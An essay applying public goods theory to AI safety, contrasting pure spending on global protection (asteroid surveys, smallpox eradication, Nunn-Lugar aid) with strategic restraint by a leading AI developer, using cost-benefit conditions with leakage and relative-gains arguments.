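# Paying Money versus Giving Up Advantage When One Actor Protects Everyone from Catastrophe

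## Two ways one actor can protect everyone

Some dangers threaten every country at once, so whoever reduces them protects everyone. A large asteroid on course for the Earth is one such danger, and an artificial intelligence (AI) system that its developers can no longer control may be another. A single state or company can reduce these dangers without waiting for the rest, either by spending money or by giving up something that would have put it ahead of its rivals.

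There is an example of each from late 2026. The United States is building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will search for asteroids and comets passing near the Earth, and in October NASA (2026), the American space agency, reported progress on the spacecraft's sunshade. If the telescope finds a dangerous asteroid in time, people in Brazil and China will benefit along with the Americans who paid for it. The purchase doesn't make any rival of the United States stronger. At the end of November Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, postponed training its next, more powerful model by at least six weeks to work on security and safety, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Everyone may benefit from that too, but part of what Anthropic gives up is time, which its competitors can use to catch up.

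The telescope is an example of *pure spending*, which is protection that costs money but does not weaken the payer's position against its rivals. The postponement is an example of *strategic restraint*, which is protection achieved by not building, using or improving something that gives an advantage over rivals. States have a record of pure spending on behalf of the whole world. It is harder to judge how much we can learn from that record about strategic restraint, and the place to start is the economics of who pays for benefits that everyone shares.

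### Public goods and the actor who pays alone

A *public good* is a benefit that nobody can be excluded from and that isn't used up when someone enjoys it. The economist Scott Barrett used stargazing as his example in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). One person watching a meteor shower doesn't spoil the view for others, and if a town dims its lights, everyone there sees the sky better, whether or not they helped.

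Both features discourage supply. The economist Paul Samuelson noted in 1954 that serving one more user of such a good costs nothing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains, standard price theory then implies that the good should be free, and people rarely produce things they must give away. The producer also cannot exclude those who refuse to pay, so each beneficiary does best by letting others pay, which economists call *free riding*. A government can stop this within its own country by taxing everyone, but no world government can tax countries, so protection for the whole world has to come from volunteers.

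Mancur Olson turned this old observation into a general theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), and he also identified an exception. In what he called a *privileged group*, at least one member gains enough from the good to supply it alone, even if the others contribute nothing. Barrett's chapter gives a version of this condition for goods that countries either supply in full or not at all. Let C be the cost of the good and B₁ its value to the country that gains most from it. If B₁ is greater than C, some country will probably supply the good. If C is greater than B₁ but less than the good's total value to all countries, they would all gain by sharing the cost, but none would gain by paying it alone.

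Suppose a protective measure costs 10 and is worth 12 to one country, 5 to another and 3 to a third. The first country can pay the whole cost and still come out 2 ahead. If the measure cost 15 instead, it would still be worth more to the three countries together (20) than it cost, but any country that paid for it alone would lose.

Barrett's real-world example is the polio vaccine. He argued that the United States stood to gain more from a vaccine than the vaccine cost to develop, and the whole world now uses the result. An American charity, the March of Dimes, actually paid for the development, so *solo provision*, in which one actor supplies a public good without waiting for others to contribute, need not come from a government. Barrett also cautioned that a privileged group, where B₁ exceeds C, does not guarantee that a single country will end up as the sole supplier. Anomaly (2009), reviewing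 Barrett's later book, argued that when several governments could afford a good, each would rather have another buy it, so even goods that one country could profitably supply tend to be undersupplied.

### Barrett's classes of global public good

For one actor to provide a global public good alone, it must be both willing to pay and able to produce the good, and goods differ greatly in whether one actor can produce them. *Why cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) sorted global public goods by what their supply depends on, and *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Grace, 2016) reproduced Barrett's table and applied it to AI. Four of his classes matter here (the fifth covers common standards, such as those for measuring time).

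| Class | Supply depends on | Example | Do countries need to share costs? | Is an agreement hard to enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by one country or coalition | Defence against asteroids | Only if several supply it together | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort by any country | Eradicating a disease | Sometimes | Yes, unless coordination is enough |
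| Aggregate effort | The total of all efforts | Limiting climate change | Yes, with rich countries helping poor ones | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Not using nuclear weapons | No | Yes |

Asteroid defence is the easiest case for one actor to fund alone, because one good telescope finds the asteroid however little other countries do. Disease eradication requires success in every country, since one that fails to eliminate the disease can undo the whole effort, but outside money can help countries that would otherwise fail. Smallpox killed between 1.5 and 2 million people in 1967. Some poor countries could not afford to eliminate it, and about $100 million in foreign assistance over roughly ten years helped them finish the job. Barrett cited an estimate that eradication has saved the world $1.35 billion a year. Barrett also put securing nuclear materials in the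 weakest-link class. A thief needs only one badly guarded store, but a rich country can pay for another country's locks and guards. The line between goods that one actor can buy and goods that need everybody is therefore less sharp than the table suggests.

When protection depends on aggregate efforts, a lone actor can provide part of it. The first cuts in pollution are cheap, and a country will often make them for its own sake, then stop well short of what would be best for the world.

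As the row for mutual restraint shows, countries have no expense to share, but the agreement is still hard to enforce. Each country is tempted to break it. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto described this temptation long before Barrett, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reprints. Everyone gains if everyone refrains from some act, but if a single person goes ahead, that person gains a lot while the community loses very little. Pareto was thinking of harms that build up from many small contributions. The problem is worse with a technology that could cause a catastrophe, because one actor who goes ahead may be enough to cause the whole loss.

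AI safety includes problems of more than one class. Grace treated the technical problem of making very advanced AI safe as a single best effort, like asteroid defence, because once somebody has solved it, everyone can use the solution. She treated avoiding a race in which developers put speed before safety as a matter of mutual restraint. She expected that governments in charge of AI development would make a substantial attempt to solve the technical problem, provided they were not racing each other.

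### The argument from precedent

Those who are hopeful about solo provision of AI safety can put their case in three lines.

1. An AI catastrophe would hit the leader in AI along with everyone else.
2. Leading states have paid alone, or nearly alone, for protection against other dangers that threatened them along with everyone else.
3. So a leading state or firm may provide AI safety alone.

This argument is better than it may look because it doesn't depend on altruism or a treaty. If a catastrophe would kill a large part of the leading country's own population, B₁ is large enough to exceed C even when C is very large.

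These catastrophes would also be hard for a leader to escape. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, listed cyberattacks, bioterrorism and loss of control over AI systems among the risks. In September 2026, he warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of badly aligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet, which AI companies also use.

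The opening premise is more likely to hold for a state than for a firm. A government that ignores a danger to the world is ignoring a danger to its own citizens. A company's shareholders can lose only what they invested, so a purely commercial calculation leaves out nearly all of the harm, even if the people who run the company would suffer with everyone else. In either case, the leader won't act because of the danger unless it believes the danger is real.

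Even if both premises are true, the precedents support the conclusion only if AI safety requires from a leader roughly what asteroid surveys and vaccines required, which was money. Amodei's essay gives some reason to doubt this. He wrote that the risks now call for "not just investing in risk prevention, but pacing the rate of capabilities advancement". *Pacing* means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. That might be a bigger sacrifice for a leader than spending a lot of money, because of what AI developers compete over.

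### Why computing power and time are scarce

The *frontier developers* are the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceX, and several Chinese companies are some way behind. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a critical reply to Amodei, Karpf (2026) judged in September that Anthropic was winning the race.

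An AI model is a very large mathematical function, and training automatically adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. The first stage, *pretraining*, uses huge quantities of text and other data. Later stages, called *post-training*, refine the model for particular kinds of work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements come increasingly from post-training, but using more computing power in pretraining still helps. A company that postpones pretraining will therefore progress more slowly, but it can still improve its existing models.

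Even safety work that looks like pure spending can take chips and skilled people away from the race, at least until the company has bought more chips and hired more people. The largest training runs of 2025 probably took more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Work on that scale uses thousands of specialised chips, and a chip running a safety experiment cannot train a stronger model at the same time. Similarly, Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its capabilities to projects such as alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend.

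Time is even scarcer. A developer's *lead* is the time a rival would need to reach its present capability, and leads in AI are short. ABC News reported Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead loses half of it by making no progress for six weeks. A week's pause also gives up more progress than it used to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

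### Three versions of the objection

The objection to the argument from precedent is that the earlier cases required payment, while AI safety may require restraint. People can mean at least three things by this, and a reply to one may not answer the others.

They may mean that the cost is larger. A leader that would pay for a telescope might not pay for AI safety, because C is now larger than B₁. This is probably the weakest of the three as an objection in principle, since it depends only on the amounts involved. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, far more than the foreign assistance for smallpox eradication, even after adjusting for decades of inflation. AI safety may well cost more than any precedent did. But the benefit to the leader is also larger, and if one payer is not enough, several can split the cost.

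The objection may instead be that giving up a lead differs in kind from spending money. When the United States buys a telescope, China is no stronger than before. When a leading developer pauses, its rivals gain the relative position it loses. A government or company might be willing to spend billions but not to give up three months. (International relations scholars have long disputed whether states care about their gains relative to a rival's or only about the size of their own.) Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead, as though these were separate losses. This version of the objection depends on how separate they are. If a company can sell a month of its lead for a known price, or buy the month back with more chips, then lost time is just another expense and the objection is only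 about its size. But if losing the lead means that a rival sets the terms from then on, no sum of money can make up for it.

Restraint by one actor may also fail to protect anyone, however rich and generous that actor is. If the leader stops and the others carry on, a different laboratory, perhaps a more careless one, will build the dangerous system somewhat later. In Barrett's notation, the problem is now that B₁ has shrunk rather than that C is too high, because the leader's restraint will not protect it.

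If only the leader can build the dangerous system, its restraint protects everyone from that system, but only for about as long as its lead lasts. Amodei conceded that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If so, a leader that slows down might also slow the others a little. The protection may therefore be partial, rather than all or nothing, when the others carry on.

Amodei's own plan from September drew much the same line between what one company can do alone and what it cannot. Anthropic committed itself, without waiting for others, to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. Amodei did not propose that Anthropic slow down alone. He left limits on the rate of progress to coordination among companies in democratic countries, with government support, and after that to coordination between governments across the world. He wrote that coordinated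 pacing would buy time without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead, which implies that one company pacing itself alone would sacrifice some of both. He is not neutral, since Anthropic is in front and has good reason to want its competitors bound by the same limits.

The three versions, tested one by one below, call for different remedies. If the problem is a larger cost, a richer actor could pay or several could share the bill. If the problem is a lost position, the actor needs some assurance about what rivals will do with the time it gives them. If restraint by one actor doesn't protect everyone, only an agreement that binds the others will help.

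## Public goods theory on payments and on restraint

Barrett's test for solo provision requires the actor's own benefit, B₁, to be greater than the cost, C. When the good is protection against a possible catastrophe, B₁ is the reduction in the catastrophe's probability multiplied by what the actor itself would lose if it happened. Together, these give one condition for paying alone and another for holding back alone.

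### The two conditions

Let Δp be the fall in probability that a protective measure achieves, L the actor's own loss if the catastrophe happens, and C the cost of the measure. An actor gains by paying alone if

Δp × L > C

Other countries' losses don't appear in this condition, and neither do their contributions.

Strategic restraint alters both sides of the inequality. If one actor holds back while others carry on or speed up, they undo some of the risk reduction. Let ℓ stand for *leakage*, the share that they undo. The actor also loses ground to its rivals, so the value of the lost position, V, joins the ordinary cost. Restraint by one actor is worthwhile for that actor if

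(1 − ℓ) × Δp × L > C + V

In this second condition, Δp is how much restraint would permanently reduce risk if rivals did nothing to offset the reduction. If a developer pauses for six months, learns nothing and then builds the same system in the same way, Δp is close to zero because the pause mostly delayed the danger.

Both conditions treat a 1 percent chance of losing $100 as equal to losing $1. Governments and companies may be more cautious about disasters, or less cautious if the people in charge expect to be gone before one happens. Either attitude would change the threshold, but it would still depend on the same quantities.

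### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost the leading state $50 trillion. For $30 billion, the state can fund safety research that lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The expected benefit to the state is 0.001 × $50 trillion, or $50 billion, so it gains by paying even if nobody else contributes.

The state could also stop its own developers from building a kind of system that carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. This would be worth $500 billion to the state if no rival built the system either. The restraint costs $200 billion, of which $50 billion is lost output and $150 billion is lost position.

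| Measure | Leakage | Change in catastrophe risk (percentage points) | Benefit to the leader | Cost to the leader | Does the leader gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 0% | −0.1 | $50 billion | $30 billion | Yes |
| Restraint | 20% | −0.8 | $400 billion | $200 billion | Yes |
| Restraint | 80% | −0.2 | $100 billion | $200 billion | No |
| Restraint | 120% | +0.2 | −$100 billion | $200 billion | No |

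The restraint breaks even at 60 percent leakage, where the remaining benefit is exactly $200 billion.

At 80 percent leakage the leader won't hold back, even though doing so would reduce the risk twice as much as the research does. The world as a whole might well be better off if the leader did hold back. If the catastrophe would cost other countries another $100 trillion, the restraint is worth $200 billion to them. They could cover the leader's $100 billion shortfall and still be better off. But each country would rather somebody else covered it, which is the free-rider problem again.

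At 120 percent leakage, compensating the leader for stepping aside would increase the risk. A less careful rival would build the system with a 1.2 percent chance of catastrophe, and the leader would have given up $200 billion. This can happen, but a leader that wants to carry on has a motive to think its rivals are that careless, so its claims of very high leakage deserve some suspicion.

For a company worth $1 trillion whose owners count only the value of their shares, L is $1 trillion. The research is then worth $1 billion to them, and the restraint is worth at most $10 billion, even with no leakage.

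### How rivals undo restraint

The idea of leakage comes from environmental economics. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* describes the worry behind the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. If some countries cut their production and use of these chemicals, both could shift to countries outside the treaty. Barrett also notes that, even without trade, if each extra tonne of pollution does more damage than the one before, cuts by some countries make the remaining pollution less harmful and give the others less reason to cut their own.

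A shift like the one in production could happen with AI. Customers who want the withheld model may buy the nearest substitute, and the rival that sells it can spend the revenue on chips. Engineers and investors may also move to rivals. A rival may also work harder because it now has a better chance of taking the lead.

But the leader's restraint may also slow followers by leaving them less to copy, and they may feel less pressure to cut corners when nobody is extending a lead over them. If these effects were strong enough, leakage would be negative, and the leader's restraint would reduce the risk by more than its own share. Which response is stronger depends on the structure of the race, which economists have modeled mathematically.

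Pure spending has less of this problem. When the United States pays to search for asteroids, other countries don't respond by increasing the risk of an impact. Countries that were already funding searches might cut their budgets, but that can't happen when one actor is the only funder. AI safety research has somewhat more of the problem, because a developer with better safety tools may decide to build something riskier.

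Leakage also depends on policy. The members of the Montreal Protocol threatened to restrict trade with countries that stayed out, and they implicitly threatened Russia too when it looked likely to break its obligations. Barrett argued that leakage made these threats believable. Trade restrictions normally hurt the countries that impose them, but members that had cut their own production had a strong interest in stopping it from moving abroad. The commitment was also fairly cheap to keep because, as Anomaly noted, the chemicals had inexpensive and effective substitutes. A state that holds back on AI might likewise reduce leakage by restricting exports of the chips its rivals need, but it would then be coercing others as well as restraining itself.

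### Why a rival's gain might matter

The size of V depends on why the actor minds losing ground. For much of the late 1980s and early 1990s, political scientists debated whether states care about *relative gains*, meaning how much they gain compared with a rival.

Those who said yes were mostly realists, who start from the fact that no higher authority protects states. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, drew on Kenneth Waltz's argument that an insecure state considering a deal must ask "Who will gain more?", because a partner that gets two-thirds of the benefit might use it to damage or destroy the state that got one-third. Grieco concluded that all states are "defensive positionalists", meaning that they fear others will rise above them, whether or not they want to rise above others themselves.

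Grieco also put this into a formula, which Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, discussed critically. In words, it is

value of a deal = own gain − k × (partner's gain − own gain)

where k measures how sensitive the state is to the gap. Grieco thought k was always above zero, even between allies, and likened it to a term in an older model of arms races that measures one state's fear of another. In Lieshout's example, a state gains 25 from a deal and its partner gains 60, so the gap is 35. If k is 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 24.5 = 0.5 and the state accepts. If k were 1, the deal would be worth −10 and the state would refuse. Lieshout used the example to show that the formula is more favourable to cooperation than Grieco's own verbal claim, which was that a state will turn down even a large gain if its partner gains more.

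The verbal claim would also rule out a lot of provision by a single state. The protective measure from the earlier example costs 10 and is worth 12 to the country that pays and 5 to a second country, so the payer gains 2 and the second country, which pays nothing, gains 5. A state that refused whenever another state gained more would never buy the measure. Under the formula, it buys the measure as long as k is below two-thirds. So a state that pays alone for a telescope can't be very sensitive to gaps of this kind, presumably because a rival can't use its own safety from asteroids to hurt anyone.

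Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, made a more general argument of this sort. Powell's model derived states' concern for relative gains from the constraints they face, whereas earlier scholars had mostly treated it as a preference that states either have or lack. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point (2024)* explains the argument by comparing states to firms, whose behaviour changes with their situation even though their aim stays the same. One such constraint is how much war would harm the states that fight it. If the harm would be small and a rival could turn its gain into a successful attack, even a state that cares only about its own welfare has to worry about the rival gaining more than it does. If an attack would be suicidal, the state can let the rival gain more.

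This fits an older argument by Jervis (1978) that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm, when mutual failure does a lot, and when defence has the advantage over attack. In the restraint condition, V includes the harm from being exploited, and L includes the harm from mutual failure. V is smaller if the rival can't do much with the advantage it gains.

Snidal (1991) showed in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two actors but matters much less when there are more than two. An example gives part of the intuition. Suppose a deal gives one state 3 and its partner 5. If they are the only two states, the first falls 2 behind its only rival. If there are eight other states that gain nothing, it still falls 2 behind its partner but moves 3 ahead of each of the other eight.

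Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) debated the issue in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist case, and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other reasons for states to be sensitive to gaps in gains. Snidal replied with a further proof that his result, that concern about relative gains weakens as the number of states grows, didn't depend on the assumptions Grieco disliked. Under other assumptions, though, this concern can stay strong as the number grows, and Snidal allowed that it may affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states dominate.

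Snidal's result is less reassuring for a leader that holds back alone than for one considering an agreement. The first state in the deal above gained on everyone outside the deal, but a leader that pauses alone loses ground to all its competitors at once. Having more competitors may also raise leakage, since more of them might build what the leader didn't.

Even scholars whom Grieco criticised accepted that relative gains could matter in some cases. Robert Keohane expected them to obstruct cooperation only over things like status, where one actor's rise is another's fall, and Charles Lipson expected states to be sensitive to them only in security matters. Governments that see advanced AI as a source of cyberweapons will treat it as a security matter, so V is probably large for states under almost any theory.

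### Whether every cost is really money

Pure spending and strategic restraint may not be sharply distinct. Money is useful in nearly every contest between states. A state that buys a $1 billion telescope could have bought ten fighter aircraft at $100 million each, so the purchase leaves it slightly weaker against its rivals. States also buy military position with money every year, and an AI company may be able to make up lost time by buying more chips. The restraint condition seems to imply this too, since it adds V to C in dollars. The precedents and AI safety may therefore differ only in degree.

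Any large payment affects the payer's position at least a little, so in practice pure spending means spending whose effect on that position is too small to matter.

The best reply is to ask whether the protector has to give up some of the resource that the rivals are competing for. The United States can buy a telescope without giving up aircraft, because it can tax, borrow or cut other spending. A poor country in the middle of a war might have to take the money for the same telescope from its defence budget.

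An AI company with plenty of cash could give $1 billion to outside safety researchers and keep developing more capable models much as before. If suppliers had sold out of new chips, running safety experiments on the company's own chips would slow that development. Whether a safety measure costs only money therefore depends on who takes it and what is scarce at the time.

The value of a lost position is also hard to estimate, partly because it isn't proportional to the time lost. A developer that gives up two months of a twelve-month lead is still comfortably first, so V may be close to zero, but a developer that gives up four months when it leads by three falls to second. If most of the rewards go to whoever is first, the last few weeks of a lead may be worth more than all the rest.

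Rivals also respond when a leader spends money to regain its old position. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy (2018)* models states that are unsure whether others want their territory. A state that arms itself to deter an attack then benefits less from the status quo, which makes other states less secure and sets off a feedback loop. The leader's spending could start a similar loop, in which all the rivals spend more without improving their positions.

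Even if every lost advantage had a known price, paying it would compensate the leader without making restraint more effective, because it would change only the right-hand side of the condition. Suppose a benefactor repaid the leader in full, so that C + V fell to zero. At 80 percent leakage, the leader would now gain by holding back. At 120 percent, holding back would still make a catastrophe more likely, and the benefactor would be paying for it.

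### When the shared loss is very large

The $50 trillion in the example may be far too low for a catastrophe that kills much of the leader's own population. If the leader puts its loss at $500 trillion, ten times as much, then the restraint that failed at 80 percent leakage brings a benefit of $1 trillion for a cost of $200 billion. Rearranging the condition gives the highest leakage at which restraint still makes sense:

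ℓ < 1 − (C + V) / (Δp × L)

With the larger loss, this limit rises from 60 percent to 96 percent. This result is the theory's best support for the hope that a leader might hold back alone.

Lieshout made a related point, arguing that Grieco had ignored what happens to a state if it refuses to cooperate. A state may hate that an ally will gain far more from an alliance than it will, and join anyway because the alternative is certain destruction. Lieshout also used the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face, which is still better than crashing.

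But in Chicken, one driver can prevent the crash by swerving, so there is no leakage. An AI developer that holds back prevents the catastrophe only if no developer behind it causes the same one. As L grows, the limit on leakage approaches 100 percent but never exceeds it. If leakage is above 100 percent, a larger loss strengthens the case against restraint. With 120 percent leakage and a loss of $500 trillion, holding back causes the leader $1 trillion of expected harm, ten times as much as before.

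V may also grow with L. A government might believe that a hostile power that won the AI race would subjugate it, and count that as a loss of $250 trillion, half as bad as the catastrophe. If holding back makes this outcome 1 percentage point more likely, V is $2.5 trillion. Restraint is then worthwhile at 20 percent leakage, where the benefit is $4 trillion, but still not at 80 percent. Two governments that agree about the danger of AI could therefore disagree about restraint because one is more afraid of its rival.

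The leader also can't count on the size of the danger to make others cooperate. Barrett found that cooperation is often hardest when there is most to gain from it. In those cases, only severe penalties would deter free riders, but such penalties often harm the countries imposing them so much that nobody believes the threat.

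## The historical record of paying alone

People who expect a leader to pay for everyone's safety can point to several American programmes. The United States has searched for dangerous asteroids and tested a way to deflect one, given money to eradicate smallpox, helped to dismantle and guard Soviet weapons, and removed bomb-grade uranium from research reactors abroad. The sums were small compared with what the country could afford, and its rivals gained little or nothing. But other countries contributed more than the usual account suggests, and critics of the work on Soviet weapons argued that it was helping a rival to rearm.

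### Asteroids

In 2005 Congress told NASA to find, by 2020, at least 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids and comets that measure 140 metres or more across, but it set aside no money for the search. For five years NASA spent less than $4 million a year on it. Dreier (2019), in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, put that at about 0.02 percent of NASA's spending, less than the travel budget for its headquarters staff. Spending on planetary defence reached $157 million in 2019, still only 0.73 percent of the agency's budget.

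The most expensive item is the NEO Surveyor telescope, with a lifetime cost of $1.6 billion, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). In 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit in the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART). The Planetary Society's *Cost of the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) mission* puts the total cost at $324.5 million.

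Of the four cases, asteroid defense comes closest to one actor paying alone, though NASA has had some help. The *Final DART Technical Report to the National Aeronautics and Space Administration* describes DART as part of a joint project with the European and Italian space agencies, and Europe has since launched its own spacecraft to study the result of DART's impact. Observers from about 30 countries also share their findings through a warning network that NASA coordinates.

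The United States gave up no strategic advantage over anyone. The closest it came was through the US Space Force, which helps to track asteroids and report fireballs in the atmosphere. Publishing such data might reveal a little about what American sensors can see.

Even so, NASA paid late. It had expected NEO Surveyor to need $174.2 million in the 2023 budget year, but the project received $90 million. The NASA Office of Inspector General blamed funding constraints for raising the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and delaying the launch from 2026 to 2028. By April 2025, NASA had found about 45 percent of the larger objects, half the share Congress had asked it to find by 2020.

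The money also came partly for reasons that had little to do with protection. Dreier, who works for The Planetary Society, a group that campaigns for space exploration, pointed out that the arguments for the search were the same in 2010 as in 2005. But by 2010 the White House wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid, and NASA needed to find suitable ones. A second increase accompanied a plan to tow a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon. The White House had settled on that increase before a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013 and injured more than 1,000 people, so the meteor did not prompt it.

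Congress then began to fund DART before NASA had formally proposed it. Dreier thought this was probably because the Maryland laboratory that managed DART had no other planetary missions coming up. This is an inference about motives, but the timing supports it. If Dreier is right, protection from asteroids was not enough on its own to persuade Congress to fund the mission.

### Smallpox

Smallpox is a poor example of solo provision because the United States paid for only a small part of the campaign. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, a chapter of the official history of the World Health Organization's campaign, lists American contributions of $25.0 million between 1967 and 1979. That was more than any other country gave. Sweden contributed $15.7 million and the Soviet Union $8.8 million. But international spending came to $98 million in all, and the countries that still had smallpox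 spent roughly another $200 million, so the American contribution was about 8 percent of the total. (The United States also paid membership dues to the World Health Organization, which spent some of its regular budget on the campaign.)

The dollar figure for the Soviet Union is also misleadingly low. Between 1958 and 1979 the Soviet Union donated more than 1.4 billion doses of vaccine, while the United States donated about 190 million. Donors set the value of their own donations, which averaged $17 per thousand doses, but production in an industrialised country cost $30 to $40 per thousand. At that cost, the Soviet vaccine was worth $42 million to $56 million, roughly twice the whole American contribution. This calculation is rough because some of the doses predate 1967 and Soviet production may have been cheaper, but no reasonable correction would make the United States the sole provider.

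The Soviet Union had also proposed the campaign. *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020) describes the intense diplomatic negotiations that followed.

The United States had a strong financial interest of its own in eradicating smallpox. It had no cases, but keeping the disease out cost it $150 million in 1968, mostly for vaccinating people and the working time they lost, according to *Lessons and Benefits*, another chapter of the same history. Its contributions to eradication averaged $1.9 million a year, or 1.3 percent of that cost. By a 1985 estimate, the country was saving as much every 26 days as it had contributed in total.

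The campaign, including what the poorer countries spent, cost about as much as the United States spent in two years on protecting itself. So B₁ was much greater than C, and the United States would have gained even if it had paid for everything. It couldn't have carried out the campaign alone, though, because each affected country had to let vaccinators in, and tens of thousands of local staff had to find cases and contain outbreaks.

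Governments were reluctant to pay even the small amounts the campaign needed. In 1966 the World Health Assembly approved $2.4 million for the first year by a very narrow margin. In July 1975, when only a few countries still had smallpox, the staff expected to be $1.2 million short for the following year. *Lessons and Benefits* suggests that governments were reluctant partly because people who never fall ill don't thank them for it, and partly because officials plan three to five years ahead, which made it hard to keep them interested for longer than about six.

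None of this weakened the United States' position against the Soviet Union, because eradicating smallpox didn't make either country more dangerous to the other.

### Soviet weapons

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its nuclear weapons were in four countries: Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Congress responded with Cooperative Threat Reduction, also called Nunn-Lugar after the two senators who proposed it. The programme used American defence money to transport, store, guard and destroy Soviet weapons.

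Congress gave the Nunn-Lugar programme $300 million to $400 million a year until 1998 and $403 million to $475.5 million a year from 1999 to 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*. That adds up to roughly $5 billion. The Defense Department's budget was above $250 billion in each of those years, so the programme took between 0.1 and 0.2 percent of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* reports that related work by the Energy and State Departments later brought the total to more than $1 billion a year.

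The recipients were supposed to share some of the costs, but often could not or would not. For example, the United States had allocated $330 million to build a storage site for nuclear materials in Russia, but Russia's atomic energy ministry fell behind on its contribution.

In return, the United States faced fewer missiles and had less reason to fear that terrorists would get a bomb. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent all their warheads to Russia, and 600 kilograms of enriched uranium went from Kazakhstan to a secure site in Tennessee. William Perry, Secretary of Defense in the mid-1990s, called the programme "defense by other means".

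### Did the aid pay for Russian weapons?

Some members of Congress thought the United States was also paying for Russia's defence. Money is *fungible*, so if somebody pays one of your bills, you can spend what you save on something else. In the debate over the 1997 budget, Representative Solomon said that "if we are giving them this money, it is freeing up other money". Russia was building new missiles while the United States paid to dismantle Russia's old ones. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that the aid had eased the Russian military's budget problems and freed resources for modernising its forces and for the war in Chechnya. If so, Threat Reduction was not pure spending, because it also strengthened a rival.

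Supporters replied that Russia received equipment and services for particular jobs, and so had no cash to divert. They also said that without American help, Russia would have modernised its forces anyway and neglected the safe disposal of its old weapons.

The point about cash is weak because a government that receives for free what it was about to buy saves the purchase price, just as if it had been given the money. But if Russia would never have done the job, it saved nothing when the United States did it. The dispute therefore depends on what Russia would have spent on each job without the aid, which nobody could observe directly. The evidence suggests that Russia would have paid for some parts of the programme but not others.

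The critics' case is strongest for missiles that Russia had already promised to eliminate under the START I arms control treaty. Russia began that work before much American aid arrived, and the Clinton administration did not dispute that Russia could probably have complied without any. The administration argued instead that the aid made the work safer and faster. That may be true, but some of the money probably did replace Russian spending.

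For guarding nuclear materials, the critics' case is much weaker. In September 1998 American visitors to the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow saw 100 kilograms of weapons-usable uranium with nobody guarding it, because the institute couldn't afford guards, according to the Carnegie Endowment (1999). American money for security can't have freed much Russian money if Russia wasn't paying for security. (The same evidence is bad news for the programme in another way, since power cuts at Russian sites had made American surveillance equipment useless.)

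The main worry was about Russia's forces, but aid also went to Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The question there is whether it helped persuade them to give up their weapons. They had agreed to do so in 1992, then began to question the commitment and complain about the costs. The Clinton administration said its promise of help had played a significant part in persuading them. Sceptics replied that little of the money had arrived by the time the three countries gave up their weapons. That timing doesn't refute the administration, because a credible promise can change a decision before anyone spends the money.

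The size of the aid puts a rough limit on the damage. Von Twickel (2012) reported that, according to Russia's Foreign Ministry, some $5 billion had gone to Russia since 1992, or about $250 million a year. If half of that replaced Russian spending, the subsidy was about $125 million a year. The true figure could be lower, because the Pentagon hired American firms and Russia might have done some of the work more cheaply. In return, weapons that could have reached American cities were destroyed earlier. The aid probably did a small amount of strategic harm, outweighed by its strategic benefit.

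Russia arguably exposed itself more than the United States did. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2015), some high-ranking Russian officials complained that American specialists were learning state secrets at military sites, and called this unacceptable and even humiliating. In October 2012 Russia decided not to extend the programme beyond May 2013. The United States had been willing to pay most of the bill, but the programme could protect it and others only as long as Russia allowed access.

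### Uranium in research reactors

Many research reactors run on highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in a nuclear bomb. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, the United States exported this fuel to 34 countries and now takes it back. It also helps other countries return Russian-origin fuel to Russia.

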